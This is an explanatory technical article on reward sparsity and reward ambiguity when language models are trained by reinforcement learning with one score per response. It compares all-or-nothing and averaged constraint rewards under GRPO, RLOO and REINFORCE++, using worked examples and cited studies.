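# Reward sparsity and reward ambiguity when language models are trained on one score per response

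## How a single score per response trains a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by giving each of its responses a numerical reward and shifting the model towards the responses that earned more. When a response has to meet several requirements, reducing the outcome to one number can cause two problems, reward sparsity and reward ambiguity. Reward sparsity can occur when a response scores 1 for meeting every requirement and 0 otherwise, because a weak model may never score 1 and so have nothing to learn from. Reward ambiguity can occur when the score is the share of requirements met, because responses that meet different requirements can receive the same credit.

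An ordinary instruction may ask for a notice under 100 words with no bullet points, and a programming exercise may come with twenty unit tests. Developers usually train a model this way late, once it can already write fluent text. The choice between the two numbers determines which of the model's attempts training reinforces, and by how much.

### Policies, prompts and responses

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a random draw picks the next token. The same prompt therefore yields different responses on different runs. In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and a language model fits that description. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*,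 write the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

The checker scores the finished text, so the reward arrives at the last token and every earlier token earns zero. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) concluded from this in *Back to Basics* that token-by-token modelling is unnecessary in this setting, and they treat the whole response as a single action with a single reward. Their experiments used reward models trained on human preferences instead of checklists of requirements, but both methods give one score at the end of the response.

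### The policy gradient

Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$, the (often billions of) numbers that fix its probabilities, so as to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$. The expectation runs over prompts and over the responses the policy would give. Nobody can list all possible responses, so the gradient of $J$ (the direction in parameter space along which it rises fastest) has to come from samples. The identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ makes that possible, because it turns the gradient of an average into an average that sampling can estimate:

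$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes response $y$ more probable. The training procedure samples responses, scores them, and moves the parameters along each response's direction in proportion to its reward. This is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, and the methods below are all variations on it.

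Weighting updates by the raw reward makes them noisy. If rewards are never negative, no update directly lowers the probability of the sampled response, and a mediocre response becomes more likely just because it was sampled. Implementations therefore subtract a baseline $b$, an estimate of the expected reward, and use the difference $A=R-b$, called the advantage. This reduces the noise without changing the average update, as long as $b$ does not depend on the response being evaluated. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$, and the baseline's contribution cancels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarizes the resulting rule: a positive weight makes the sampled text more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely.

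*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses a toy model that has one parameter $\theta$ and succeeds with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$ for a success and $-p$ for a failure. At $p=0.2$, a success with advantage 1.5 contributes $1.5\times0.8=1.2$ to the update, and a failure with advantage $-0.5$ contributes $-0.5\times-0.2=0.1$. Both contributions raise $\theta$, which makes success more likely next time.

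### Constraints, verdicts and the two rewards

So far $R$ could be any number, but in the cases considered here it comes from a checklist. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, describe an instruction as a task plus a set of constraints $c_1,\dots,c_n$. They split constraints by how they are checked. A hard constraint, such as a length limit or a format, can be checked with a deterministic rule or a few lines of code. A soft constraint, such as a style or coherence requirement, can only be checked by reading the text, so a second language model judges it. Either way, the result is a verdict $v_i(y)$, equal to 1 if response $y$ meets constraint $c_i$ and 0 if not. In code generation, the constraints are usually unit tests, and each verdict comes from running the program.

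The all-or-nothing reward is the product of the verdicts, and the averaged reward is their mean:

$$R_{\text{all}}(y)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}v_i(y),\qquad R_{\text{avg}}(y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i(y).$$

A single 0 among $n$ verdicts makes their product 0 but lowers their mean by only $1/n$. The instructions in Zhang and colleagues' training set have more than five constraints each, so the product and the mean can differ widely.

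The literature has no settled names for them. The table below gives the pairs from Zhang and colleagues and from three other papers: *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), which is also on instruction following; *AdvancedIF* (2025), which grades responses against written rubrics; and *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026). The last row gives the metrics of the FollowBench benchmark, as *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports them.

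| Source | Product of verdicts | Mean of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Instruction-Level Accuracy (ILA) | Constraint-Level Accuracy (CLA) |
| *Rubrics to Tokens* | All-or-Nothing (AON) | Constraint Satisfaction Rate (CSR) |
| *AdvancedIF* | all-or-nothing reward | fractional rubric reward |
| *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* | binary reward | pass-rate reward |
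| FollowBench | Hard Satisfaction Rate (HSR) | Soft Satisfaction Rate (SSR) |

Some of these names belong to evaluation metrics, which average the same quantity over many responses. A few similar metrics differ slightly. For example, the "Micro Rubric Pass Rate" in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* pools criteria across responses before taking the percentage, so an instruction with ten criteria counts twice as much as one with five. *AdvancedIF* also defines a hybrid reward, which is half the product plus half the mean.

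### From rewards to advantages

The remaining choice is the baseline. An older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward still to come at each token, and that network is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped it and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the other responses to the same prompt supply the baseline. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses (64 per question in the original experiments; 8 or 16 is a common choice now) and computes

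$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

The full GRPO objective also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model. Neither the limit nor the penalty appears in the formula for the advantage.

Papers and code differ in how they compute the standard deviation in the denominator. Bay and Yearick use the population version, which divides the sum of squares by $G$. The open-source training library verl, which Zhang and colleagues used, calls a function that divides by $G-1$ by default, and then adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. For a group of four, the population version gives advantages about 15% larger, but their signs and ranking stay the same.

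REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to language models from earlier work by Kool and others, compares each response with the average of the rest:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that reward, as the cancellation argument requires. GRPO's group mean includes the reward, but this only scales the advantage by a constant, which the learning rate can offset. Han and Hu show that subtracting the group mean gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO advantage, as do Bay and Yearick. The substantive difference between GRPO and RLOO is that GRPO also divides by the standard deviation.

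Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to dividing by the group's standard deviation in *REINFORCE++*. A standard deviation from four or eight samples is unreliable, and they warn that it approaches zero when the rewards in a group nearly agree, making the advantage explode. The warning about explosion overstates the problem, because the numerator shrinks along with the denominator. With the sample standard deviation, no advantage can exceed $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$, which is 1.5 for a group of four. But the division does inflate small differences. Averaged rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75 produce the same GRPO advantages as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1.

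REINFORCE++ normalises over the whole training batch, typically a thousand or more responses to many prompts:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(R)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(R)}.$$

The plain version first adds to the reward a penalty for drifting from the reference model. A second version restores the comparison among responses to the same prompt by subtracting the group mean before the batch normalisation. In Hu and colleagues' test on mathematical problems with a Python tool, it averaged 24.10 against 22.58 for GRPO. They also changed the drift penalty, so the gain can't be attributed to the normalisation alone.

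All three methods apply one advantage to the whole response. *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same normalised reward to every token of an output, and verl copies one scalar to every token. This needs two minor qualifications. The drift penalty in plain REINFORCE++ varies from token to token, and the original GRPO objective averages over each response's length, so a token in a long response carries less weight than one in a short response. Neither the penalty nor the averaging depends on which tokens met or broke a constraint.

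### Four responses to one instruction

Suppose a building manager asks for a notice to tenants about a lift repair. The notice must be under 100 words, include the caretaker's phone number, use no bullet points, and have a friendly tone. Rules can check the first three constraints, but the tone needs a judge model. The policy produces a group of four responses. A meets the first two constraints, B the last two, C the first three, and D all four.

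| Response | Verdicts | All-or-nothing reward | GRPO advantage | Averaged reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.50 | −0.78 |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.50 | −0.78 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

The advantages use the sample standard deviation. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so D's advantage is $(1-0.25)/0.5=1.5$, the highest possible in a group of four. Under the averaged reward, the mean is 0.6875 and the standard deviation is about 0.239, so D's advantage is $0.3125/0.239\approx1.31$.

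Bay and Yearick prove that, for 0-or-1 rewards, GRPO's update on a prompt is always the average direction of the successes minus the average direction of the failures, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here, the update moves the model towards D and away from the average of A, B and C. It treats C as no better than A and B, although C missed only one constraint. If the reward is the average of the verdicts instead, the update moves the model towards C rather than away from it. Both rewards give A and B the same score, although their verdicts differ on every constraint.

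RLOO gives the same pattern on a different scale. Under the all-or-nothing reward, A, B and C get −0.33 and D gets 1. Under averaging, A and B get −0.25, C gets 0.08 and D gets 0.42. In plain REINFORCE++, whether a response becomes more probable also depends on the other prompts in the batch. If many of them are harder and the batch's mean averaged reward is 0.4, then A and B, at 0.5, are above the baseline and training makes both more probable. The version that subtracts the group mean first keeps A and B below the baseline.

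### Where the two terms come from

Zhang and colleagues described both problems in December 2025, in the paper that introduced Hindsight Instruction Replay (HiR), which rewrites an instruction so that a failed response counts as a success. They write that the all-or-nothing reward makes the learning signal highly sparse, because an initial model with limited ability may not produce a fully successful response even after many attempts. Averaging gives a denser signal but risks what they call "reward ambiguity", where two responses can have the same score but differ substantially in which constraints they meet.

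*Rubrics to Tokens* (April 2026) paired the terms "reward sparsity" and "reward ambiguity" in its abstract, and credits the earlier paper with the diagnosis. It describes ambiguity much like the case of A and B, where two very different responses earn identical scores by satisfying disjoint subsets of the constraints. It attributes both problems to scoring whole responses, and addresses them by assigning credit to individual tokens.

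The word "sparse" also has an older and wider use in reinforcement learning. Han and Hu call the reward sparse because only the final token of a response carries any. In that sense, the averaged reward is as sparse as the all-or-nothing one. Zhang and colleagues use the word to describe how few responses earn any reward, which depends on the policy and the prompt as well as the formula. A weak model may almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward that a strong model earns often.

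## Why a weak model gets no gradient from all-or-nothing scores

Reward sparsity means that non-zero reward is so rare that most groups give no gradient. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, offers a measure that can be used here, the fraction of prompts on which the sampled responses do not all get the same reward. The reward is sparse if that fraction is close to zero because nearly every response scores 0.

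A reward given once per response is sparse in the older sense of the word, but that alone doesn't stop learning. A model can learn well from a single reward that equals 1 half the time, but mostly doesn't learn from one that equals 0 in 999 cases out of 1,000. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) states that rewards in this setting "are not sparse", even though its subject is gradients disappearing.

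### A group without a full success

Suppose the policy had produced only responses A, B and C for the lift repair notice. None of them meets all four constraints, so each gets an all-or-nothing reward of 0. The mean and standard deviation are then also 0, and GRPO's formula becomes $(0-0)/0$, which is undefined. *SCOPE-RL* and *ExTra* (2026) set the advantages to zero by convention in this case. *BV-Blend* (2026), like verl, adds a small constant $\delta$ to the denominator, which gives $0/(0+\delta)=0$. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages are $0-0=0$. With any of these methods, each response's direction in parameter space is multiplied by zero, so the update is zero.

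If the verdicts are averaged instead of multiplied, the same three responses get rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, and their GRPO advantages are −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15. Training on these rewards would have made C more probable. Multiplying the verdicts gave all three failed responses the same reward even though they differed.

A group of full successes gives no gradient either, because its rewards are all 1. This wastes computing time but does little harm, since the model already passes the checker on that prompt. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a beneficial natural curriculum, because training concentrates on prompts at the edge of the policy's ability. The curriculum requires some prompts at that edge, and a weak model trained only on prompts with long lists of constraints may have none.

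Parameters can still move when every advantage is zero. *ExTra* points out that the objective still includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This KL penalty pulls the policy back towards where it started. Some objectives also include an entropy bonus, which makes the output more varied by rewarding the policy for spreading probability over more tokens. Neither term depends on the verdicts, so a loss curve may keep moving while the model learns nothing about the task.

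Plain REINFORCE++ is a less obvious exception. Its baseline comes from the whole batch, so if other prompts earned some reward, A, B and C all get the same negative advantage and training pushes the model away from all three. On average, these pushes help very little. The directions of all possible responses, weighted by their probabilities, sum to zero. So if a response fully succeeds with probability $p$, the average push away from a failure equals the average push towards a success multiplied by $p/(1-p)$. At $p=0.001$ that factor is about 0.001, and the rest of the push away from any one failure is noise.

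### How many groups are useful

The $G$ responses in a group are separate draws from the same policy on the same prompt. The probability that all of them fail is therefore $(1-p)^G$, and the probability that all succeed is $p^G$. A group gives a gradient under the all-or-nothing reward only if it contains both outcomes:

$$P(\text{useful group})=1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

The derivative of $p^G+(1-p)^G$ is $G\,[p^{G-1}-(1-p)^{G-1}]$, which for $G>1$ is zero only at $p=0.5$, where the chance of a useful group is highest. With eight responses per group, 99.2% of groups are useful at $p=0.5$, 57% at $p=0.1$, 7.7% at $p=0.01$ and 0.8% at $p=0.001$. When $Gp$ is small, the chance is roughly $Gp$, so halving the success rate roughly halves the number of useful groups.

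The chance that a group contains at least one full success, $1-(1-p)^G$, is pass@k with $k=G$. A model whose pass@8 is near zero on its training prompts will get almost no gradient from groups of eight.

These formulas apply to each prompt separately, so using the average success rate over a training set can give the wrong result. Suppose the policy never succeeds on half of the prompts and succeeds half the time on the others. The average success rate is 25%, and putting that into the formula gives 10% as the share of groups of eight in which every response scores zero. The actual share is just over 50%.

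Strong models also fail every attempt on some prompts. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, gave four models eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. Each model had five to eight tasks that it never fully passed. The model listed as Opus failed every attempt on eight tasks and passed every attempt on six, leaving 11 with mixed results. If each task's eight attempts had been a training group, Opus would have got a gradient from only those 11 tasks. The models listed as Gemini and Grok had mixed results on 19 tasks each.

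### From one constraint to ten

Suppose an instruction has $n$ constraints, and the policy meets each with probability $q$, independently of the others. Then $p=q^n$, and the chance that all $G$ responses in a group score zero is $(1-q^n)^G$. The table gives this chance for groups of eight.

| Chance of meeting each constraint | 1 constraint | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 34% | 78% | 99% | over 99.9% |
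| 0.7 | under 0.1% | 3.5% | 23% | 80% | 99% |
| 0.9 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 35% |

A model that meets each constraint half the time ($q=0.5$) learns well from instructions with one constraint but hardly at all from instructions with ten. With ten constraints, its full-success rate $p$ is 1 in 1,024, and a group would need about 710 responses to have an even chance of containing a full success. Getting better at single constraints helps much more than enlarging the group, since raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies $p$ by 29.

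In benchmarks that vary the number of constraints, the rate of meeting all of them falls steeply as more are added. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) added up to ten compatible instructions to the same writing tasks and up to six style rules to the same programming exercises. In both, the rate of following all the instructions at once fell far more than the rate of following individual ones. In *SWE-IF* (2025), which tests coding models, most of the advanced models followed every instruction less than 50% of the time when a task had three or more.

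How sparse the reward looks also depends on the checker. On prompts with five instructions, Harada and colleagues found that deterministic rules passed 57.4% of responses on all five, while GPT-4o as judge passed 81.5%. A lenient judge makes the reward look less sparse than it should by rewarding responses that don't follow every instruction.

### When the verdicts are not independent

Verdicts on different constraints may be correlated, which can make $p$ higher or lower than $q^n$. If the verdicts on five constraints with $q=0.5$ always agree, then $p=0.5$ and nearly every group of eight responses is useful. If two of the constraints are never both satisfied, then $p=0$ and no group size will help.

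Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured how strongly failures on different constraints are correlated. The test used 15 models and 36 types of constraint, with up to 12 constraints in a prompt and a deterministic check for each. The average correlation between pairs of verdicts was only +0.067, and 54% of pairs had a correlation within 0.05 of zero. Most of the correlation came from shared features of the output. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on the sentence count.

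That supports independence as a first approximation, but it doesn't justify putting an average into the formula. With eight constraints, the models met 40.7% of individual constraints and all eight in 5.7% of cases. The formula gives $0.407^8$, which is under 0.1% and about 75 times too low. Much of the gap probably comes from pooling strong and weak models. Two models that meet constraints 80% and 20% of the time average 50%, but their average rate of meeting all eight is 8.4%, against 0.4% for two models at 50%. Small positive correlations also add up over eight constraints. Vasileva took one response per prompt, with randomness turned off, so the correlations are across different prompts. Training depends on how verdicts vary among repeated responses to a single prompt, which could differ.

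The rate $q$ also falls as constraints are added. In Vasileva's data, the average rate of meeting a constraint was 72% for a constraint on its own, and each added constraint cut it to 92.2% of its previous level. The rate of full success therefore falls faster than it would if $q$ stayed at its single-constraint value.

A model meets some pairs of instructions together much less often than it would if they were independent. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested all 231 pairs from a pool of 22 instructions and compared how often a model met both with the product of the two separate rates. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as "at most 50 words" with "at least 150 words". Of the other 216, about 12% failed significantly more often than the product predicted, although the paper's 95% interval for that figure, 4.6% to 11.6%, does not contain it. The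 model never met both a request for exactly five bullet points and a request for a section on assumptions, though the two are compatible. It met some other pairs more often than predicted, notably those with an instruction to name sources. The negative cases matter most for training because one incompatible pair in a prompt makes full success impossible, however good the model is at everything else.

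### Small gradients and missed successes

So far the trouble has been that a finite sample misses the successes. Razin and colleagues identified a separate one in 2023, when they proved that the exact gradient, computed over all possible responses, also vanishes when rewards barely vary under the policy. Write $V(x)$ for the expected reward on prompt $x$ and $\sigma(x)$ for the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's responses. With rewards between −1 and 1, their theorem is

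$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}.$$

Here $L$ is the length of the response in tokens, and $\gamma$ limits how strongly a small change in the parameters can alter the network's raw scores for the next token. The expected reward does not appear in the bound, so a policy whose responses are all equally bad gets as little gradient as one whose responses are all equally good.

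Subtracting the baseline $V(x)$ from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so $\nabla V=\mathbb{E}[(R-V)\,\nabla\log\pi]$. If the norm of $\nabla\log\pi$ is at most $B$ for every response, the norm of the gradient is at most $B\,\mathbb{E}|R-V|\le B\sigma$. For small $\sigma$, this is tighter than the published bound. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves a bound of this form for GRPO with two-valued rewards, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within the sampled group.

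For the all-or-nothing reward, $V$ is simply $p$, and the gradient works out as

$$\nabla p=p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi\mid\text{full success}\big].$$

With $p$ at 1 in 1,024, the exact gradient is about a thousandth as long as the average direction of a success, but it isn't zero. A group of eight responses will still estimate it as zero 99% of the time, and that error is the sampling problem. More samples bring the estimate closer to the exact gradient, but they don't make the exact gradient longer.

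To separate the two problems, Razin and colleagues used classification datasets with few labels, so that they could compute exact gradients from the reward of every possible answer. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example. For some examples, they then rewarded only a label outside that set. The network almost always answered these examples incorrectly, so the standard deviation of the reward, $\sigma$, was small. On three combinations of network and dataset, reinforcement learning with exact gradients still failed to reach a high reward on those examples in reasonable time, while supervised training on the correct labels quickly reached the maximum. For a simplified linear model, they also proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$, compared with $\ln(1/\sigma)$ for supervised training.

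A higher learning rate applies to the whole batch, so prompts with varied rewards still dominate the update. The same is true of optimisers that rescale the batch gradient. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, default reinforcement learning reached a training reward of 0.101, and none of the higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures or entropy bonuses that Razin and colleagues tried did better. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.537. Running 40% of the usual supervised steps on 1% of the labelled inputs was enough to reach 96% of the reward achieved with the full supervised phase.

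Those experiments used PPO to train GPT-2 and T5-base, both tiny by current standards. GRPO partly compensates for low variance by dividing by the group's standard deviation, which gives a lone success among eight responses an advantage of 2.47. This division doesn't help when every response in the group fails.

### Runs with no reward, and runs that only looked dead

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports an early run whose binary reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. Because every response failed, every group was all zeros, and the steps used computing time without training the model. Verma blames a task far beyond the base model and the lack of easier prompts to start from. Switching to an easier task and increasing the difficulty from there got the reward moving. This is one practitioner's account, without a controlled comparison or a named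 task, but it matches the formulas. Verma now samples some groups before any run to check that their rewards vary, and decides in advance when to stop if they don't.

A reward of exactly zero can come from the training setup, even when the task isn't too hard for the model. In another of Verma's runs, on an arithmetic puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every response before it was finished, so none could pass. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, about 3% of responses were cut off and the reward rose to 2.96 out of roughly 3. A parser that fails to find the answer can also cause a reward of zero.

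A run that is learning can also be mistaken for one that has stalled. Verma nearly stopped a run of a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics because about 70% of its steps showed zero reward and zero loss. On the steps with mixed groups, the mean reward was 0.48, and the model was improving steadily. Groups whose responses all get the same score make training slower and more expensive, but they stop it only when almost every group is like that.

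### Four methods that never scored

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the complete absence of reward in a controlled setting. Their task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several branches lead out from a central node. The prompt lists the connections and names the centre and the tip of one branch, and the model has to write out the path between them. The reward is 1 for the correct path and 0 for anything else. The hard version, Degree-10-Path-10, has ten branches of length ten. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with five responses per group, and ruled out supervised training on worked solutions to see what reinforcement learning could do without it.

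They tried four methods:

- Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.
- VinePPO gives each reasoning step its own advantage. It samples continuations from before and after the step and compares how often they succeed.
- Progress Rewards do much the same, but a second model, called the prover, writes the continuations.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning changes the goal to getting at least one success in $N$ attempts, which should encourage varied responses.

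None of the four methods solved the hard task. Dr. GRPO got only groups in which every score was zero. The other three were designed for difficult problems, but they failed too. VinePPO computes each step's advantage as a difference between success rates, which is $0-0$ when no continuation succeeds. Progress Rewards had the same problem with a weak prover, so Prakash and Buvanesh tried two stronger provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. These gave non-zero advantages on roughly 50% and 60% of steps, but the model still learned nothing useful and often ended up repeating characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model in training. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning puts very large weights on failures when the failure rate is close to 1, and this also made the model repeat itself. A stronger KL penalty kept the text stable, but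 the success rate stayed at zero.

All four methods learned the task on Degree-3-Path-3, a small graph that the model could already solve about 20% of the time, so the implementations were not simply broken. At that success rate, 67% of groups of five responses are useful.

The model finally learned to solve the hard graphs with ordinary Dr. GRPO when Prakash and Buvanesh mixed an equal share of medium graphs (Degree-5-Path-5) into the training data. Some easier graphs didn't work. With Degree-2-Path-5, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, which doesn't help when there are ten. With Degree-5-Path-2, it learned to look up a connection in the list but not to backtrack. In both cases the training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. A mixture of all four kinds of graph also worked, so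 the developer doesn't have to guess the right difficulty. Prakash and Buvanesh attribute the success to reusable skills that the medium graphs teach, such as following a branch to its end and coming back.

This is good evidence that clever credit assignment can't replace a first success, though it comes from one small model on one artificial task, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether it carries over to mathematics or code. It isn't evidence against averaging verdicts, because every "dense" reward in the study derived from the same final check on the whole path, so without a correct path there was nothing to distribute. By contrast, an instruction with ten constraints has ten separate checks, and a failed response usually passes some of them. Partial credit and the relabelling method of Zhang and colleagues both use those passes.

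### Steering groups towards a 50% success rate

Other methods keep the all-or-nothing reward and try to waste fewer groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several. DAPO discards groups with equal rewards and samples replacements, GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them, and RL-ZVP builds advantages from the entropy of the policy's token choices when the rewards are all equal. Skipping prompts saves computation, but discarding groups uses more because the policy must generate replacements for responses it has already generated. Neither skipping nor discarding trains the policy on the hardest prompts.

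Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, instead try to change the success rate of the groups they sample. A good reason for their target of 50% is that it gives more contrast within a group. A group with $k$ successes out of eight contains $k(8-k)$ pairs of a success and a failure, which is 7 pairs for one success and 16 for four. Their target rests partly on the formula for useful groups, which is a weaker reason since the share of useful groups changes little near 50%. With eight responses, 94% of groups are already useful at $p=0.3$.

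The Prefix Sampling method reuses the beginnings of the policy's own responses. When one or two of eight responses succeed, it has the policy write new continuations from the opening of a successful response, which makes success more likely. When six or seven succeed, it has the policy continue from the opening of a failed response, which makes success less likely. A controller adjusts the length of the reused opening to keep the continuations' success rate near 50%. The policy is trained only on the new continuations, not on the reused tokens.

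On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Qwen3-14B trained with Prefix Sampling reached the ordinary method's best score in 66 hours instead of 133, and its best score was 0.295, compared with 0.274 for the ordinary method. Qwen3-32B took 173 hours instead of 268. Each score averages eight evaluations of a single training run, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues also tested the method with parts switched off, using a 4-billion-parameter model on a mathematics task. The ordinary method converged after 211 steps, Prefix Sampling on hard prompts alone after 186, a version that reused a prefix of fixed length after 131, and the full method after 110.

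On hard problems, Prefix Sampling needs at least one success in eight responses, because it reuses the beginning of a successful response. It discards groups with no successes, so it can speed up learning only if the model already succeeds sometimes.

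## Why an average gives very different responses the same credit

Averaging the verdicts eases reward sparsity, but the average shows only how many constraints a response met, not which ones. Responses A and B to the lift repair instruction both score 0.5, even though A met only the length limit and the phone number requirement, and B met only the friendly tone requirement and the ban on bullet points.

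Reward ambiguity means that different patterns of verdicts get the same score. An instruction with $n$ constraints has $2^n$ possible patterns but only $n+1$ possible averages, and the $\binom{n}{k}$ patterns that meet exactly $k$ constraints all average $k/n$. Six patterns score 0.5 when there are four constraints, and 252 of the 1,024 patterns do when there are ten. Scores in the middle of the scale are the most ambiguous. With ten constraints, only one pattern scores 1 and only ten score 0.9, and any two of those ten differ on just two constraints.

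Suppose a policy meets each of five constraints half the time, independently. Two of its responses get the same average score 25% of the time, but they meet exactly the same constraints only 3% of the time. If the policy meets each constraint 80% of the time, the figures are 32% and 15%. In both cases, roughly a fifth of all pairs get the same score despite meeting different constraints.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, counted how often two responses tied on real rubrics. In groups of eight responses, 5.8% of pairs tied on medical prompts and 20.6% on science prompts. These counts include pairs with identical verdicts. The rubrics also give some criteria more points than others, which makes ties rarer. Depending on the dataset and the model, 52% to 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every response in a group. Tied responses can differ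 only on the remaining criteria, so a pair like A and B, which differ on every criterion, is an extreme case.

### What the comparison within a group discards

Group-based methods compare responses with each other, but the comparison can't restore any of the information that the average dropped. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of this in *BalCapRL*. They train models to caption images, with separate scores for correctness, coverage and language quality, but the proof applies to verdicts too.

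Let $r_{i,k}$ be the score of response $i$ on requirement $k$, and let $s_i=\sum_k w_k r_{i,k}$ be its weighted sum. GRPO computes the first response's advantage $A_1$ by subtracting the group's mean from $s_1$ and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the other responses are fixed, the mean and standard deviation depend on the first response only through $s_1$, and so does $A_1$. Any change to the individual scores that does not change $s_1$ therefore does not change $A_1$. Subtracting B's verdicts from A's gives $(1,1,-1,-1)$, which sums to zero, so replacing A with B changes no advantage in the group. The argument does not depend on GRPO's specific formula, and it also holds for RLOO and REINFORCE++.

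Responses A and B have the same advantage but cause different updates, because each advantage multiplies its own response's direction in parameter space, $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, and those directions differ. Ye and colleagues conclude that such responses are "indistinguishable to the optimizer", which is true only of their advantages. Much of the case against averaging depends on treating their updates as the same too.

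If every response in a group gets the same score, there is no update. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe a group of three responses scored on two yes-or-no rewards. The first two responses earn only the first reward, and the third earns only the second. Every total is 1, so every advantage is 0, although the responses differ. An averaged reward can therefore leave a group with no update, as an all-or-nothing reward can, but only when the whole group ties exactly. Liu and colleagues propose normalising each reward separately before adding them, but the advantages in their example would still be 0, because the second reward is always one minus the first and the two normalised values cancel.

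### Ties, shared credit and hidden losses

Papers use the word "ambiguity", or make the same complaint in other words, about several problems that need different remedies. *Rubrics to Tokens* uses it for tied scores, which it describes as a cause of coarse credit assignment.

The same paper also criticizes GRPO for giving every token in a response the same advantage. If an instruction forbids mathematical formulas and a response contains one, the penalty should apply only to the formula, but it also applies to the well-written sentences around it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a robot that takes ten actions and reaches its goal. Training makes all ten more likely, including any that were useless or harmful. Averaging doesn't cause this problem, which would also arise with an all-or-nothing reward, with only one constraint, or if no two responses ever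 tied.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that, when two scores differ, preferring the higher-scoring response could teach the model to neglect a constraint that only the lower-scoring one met. In the lift repair group, C scores 0.75 and B scores 0.5, but C lacks B's friendly tone. Moving the policy from B towards C improves the notice overall but makes its tone worse.

These problems would remain even if the judge made no mistakes. A and B tie even when all eight of their verdicts are right. Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge each response against each criterion three times, and its verdicts differed from the consensus only 1.27% of the time. That measures consistency, not accuracy, since a judge can make the same mistake three times.

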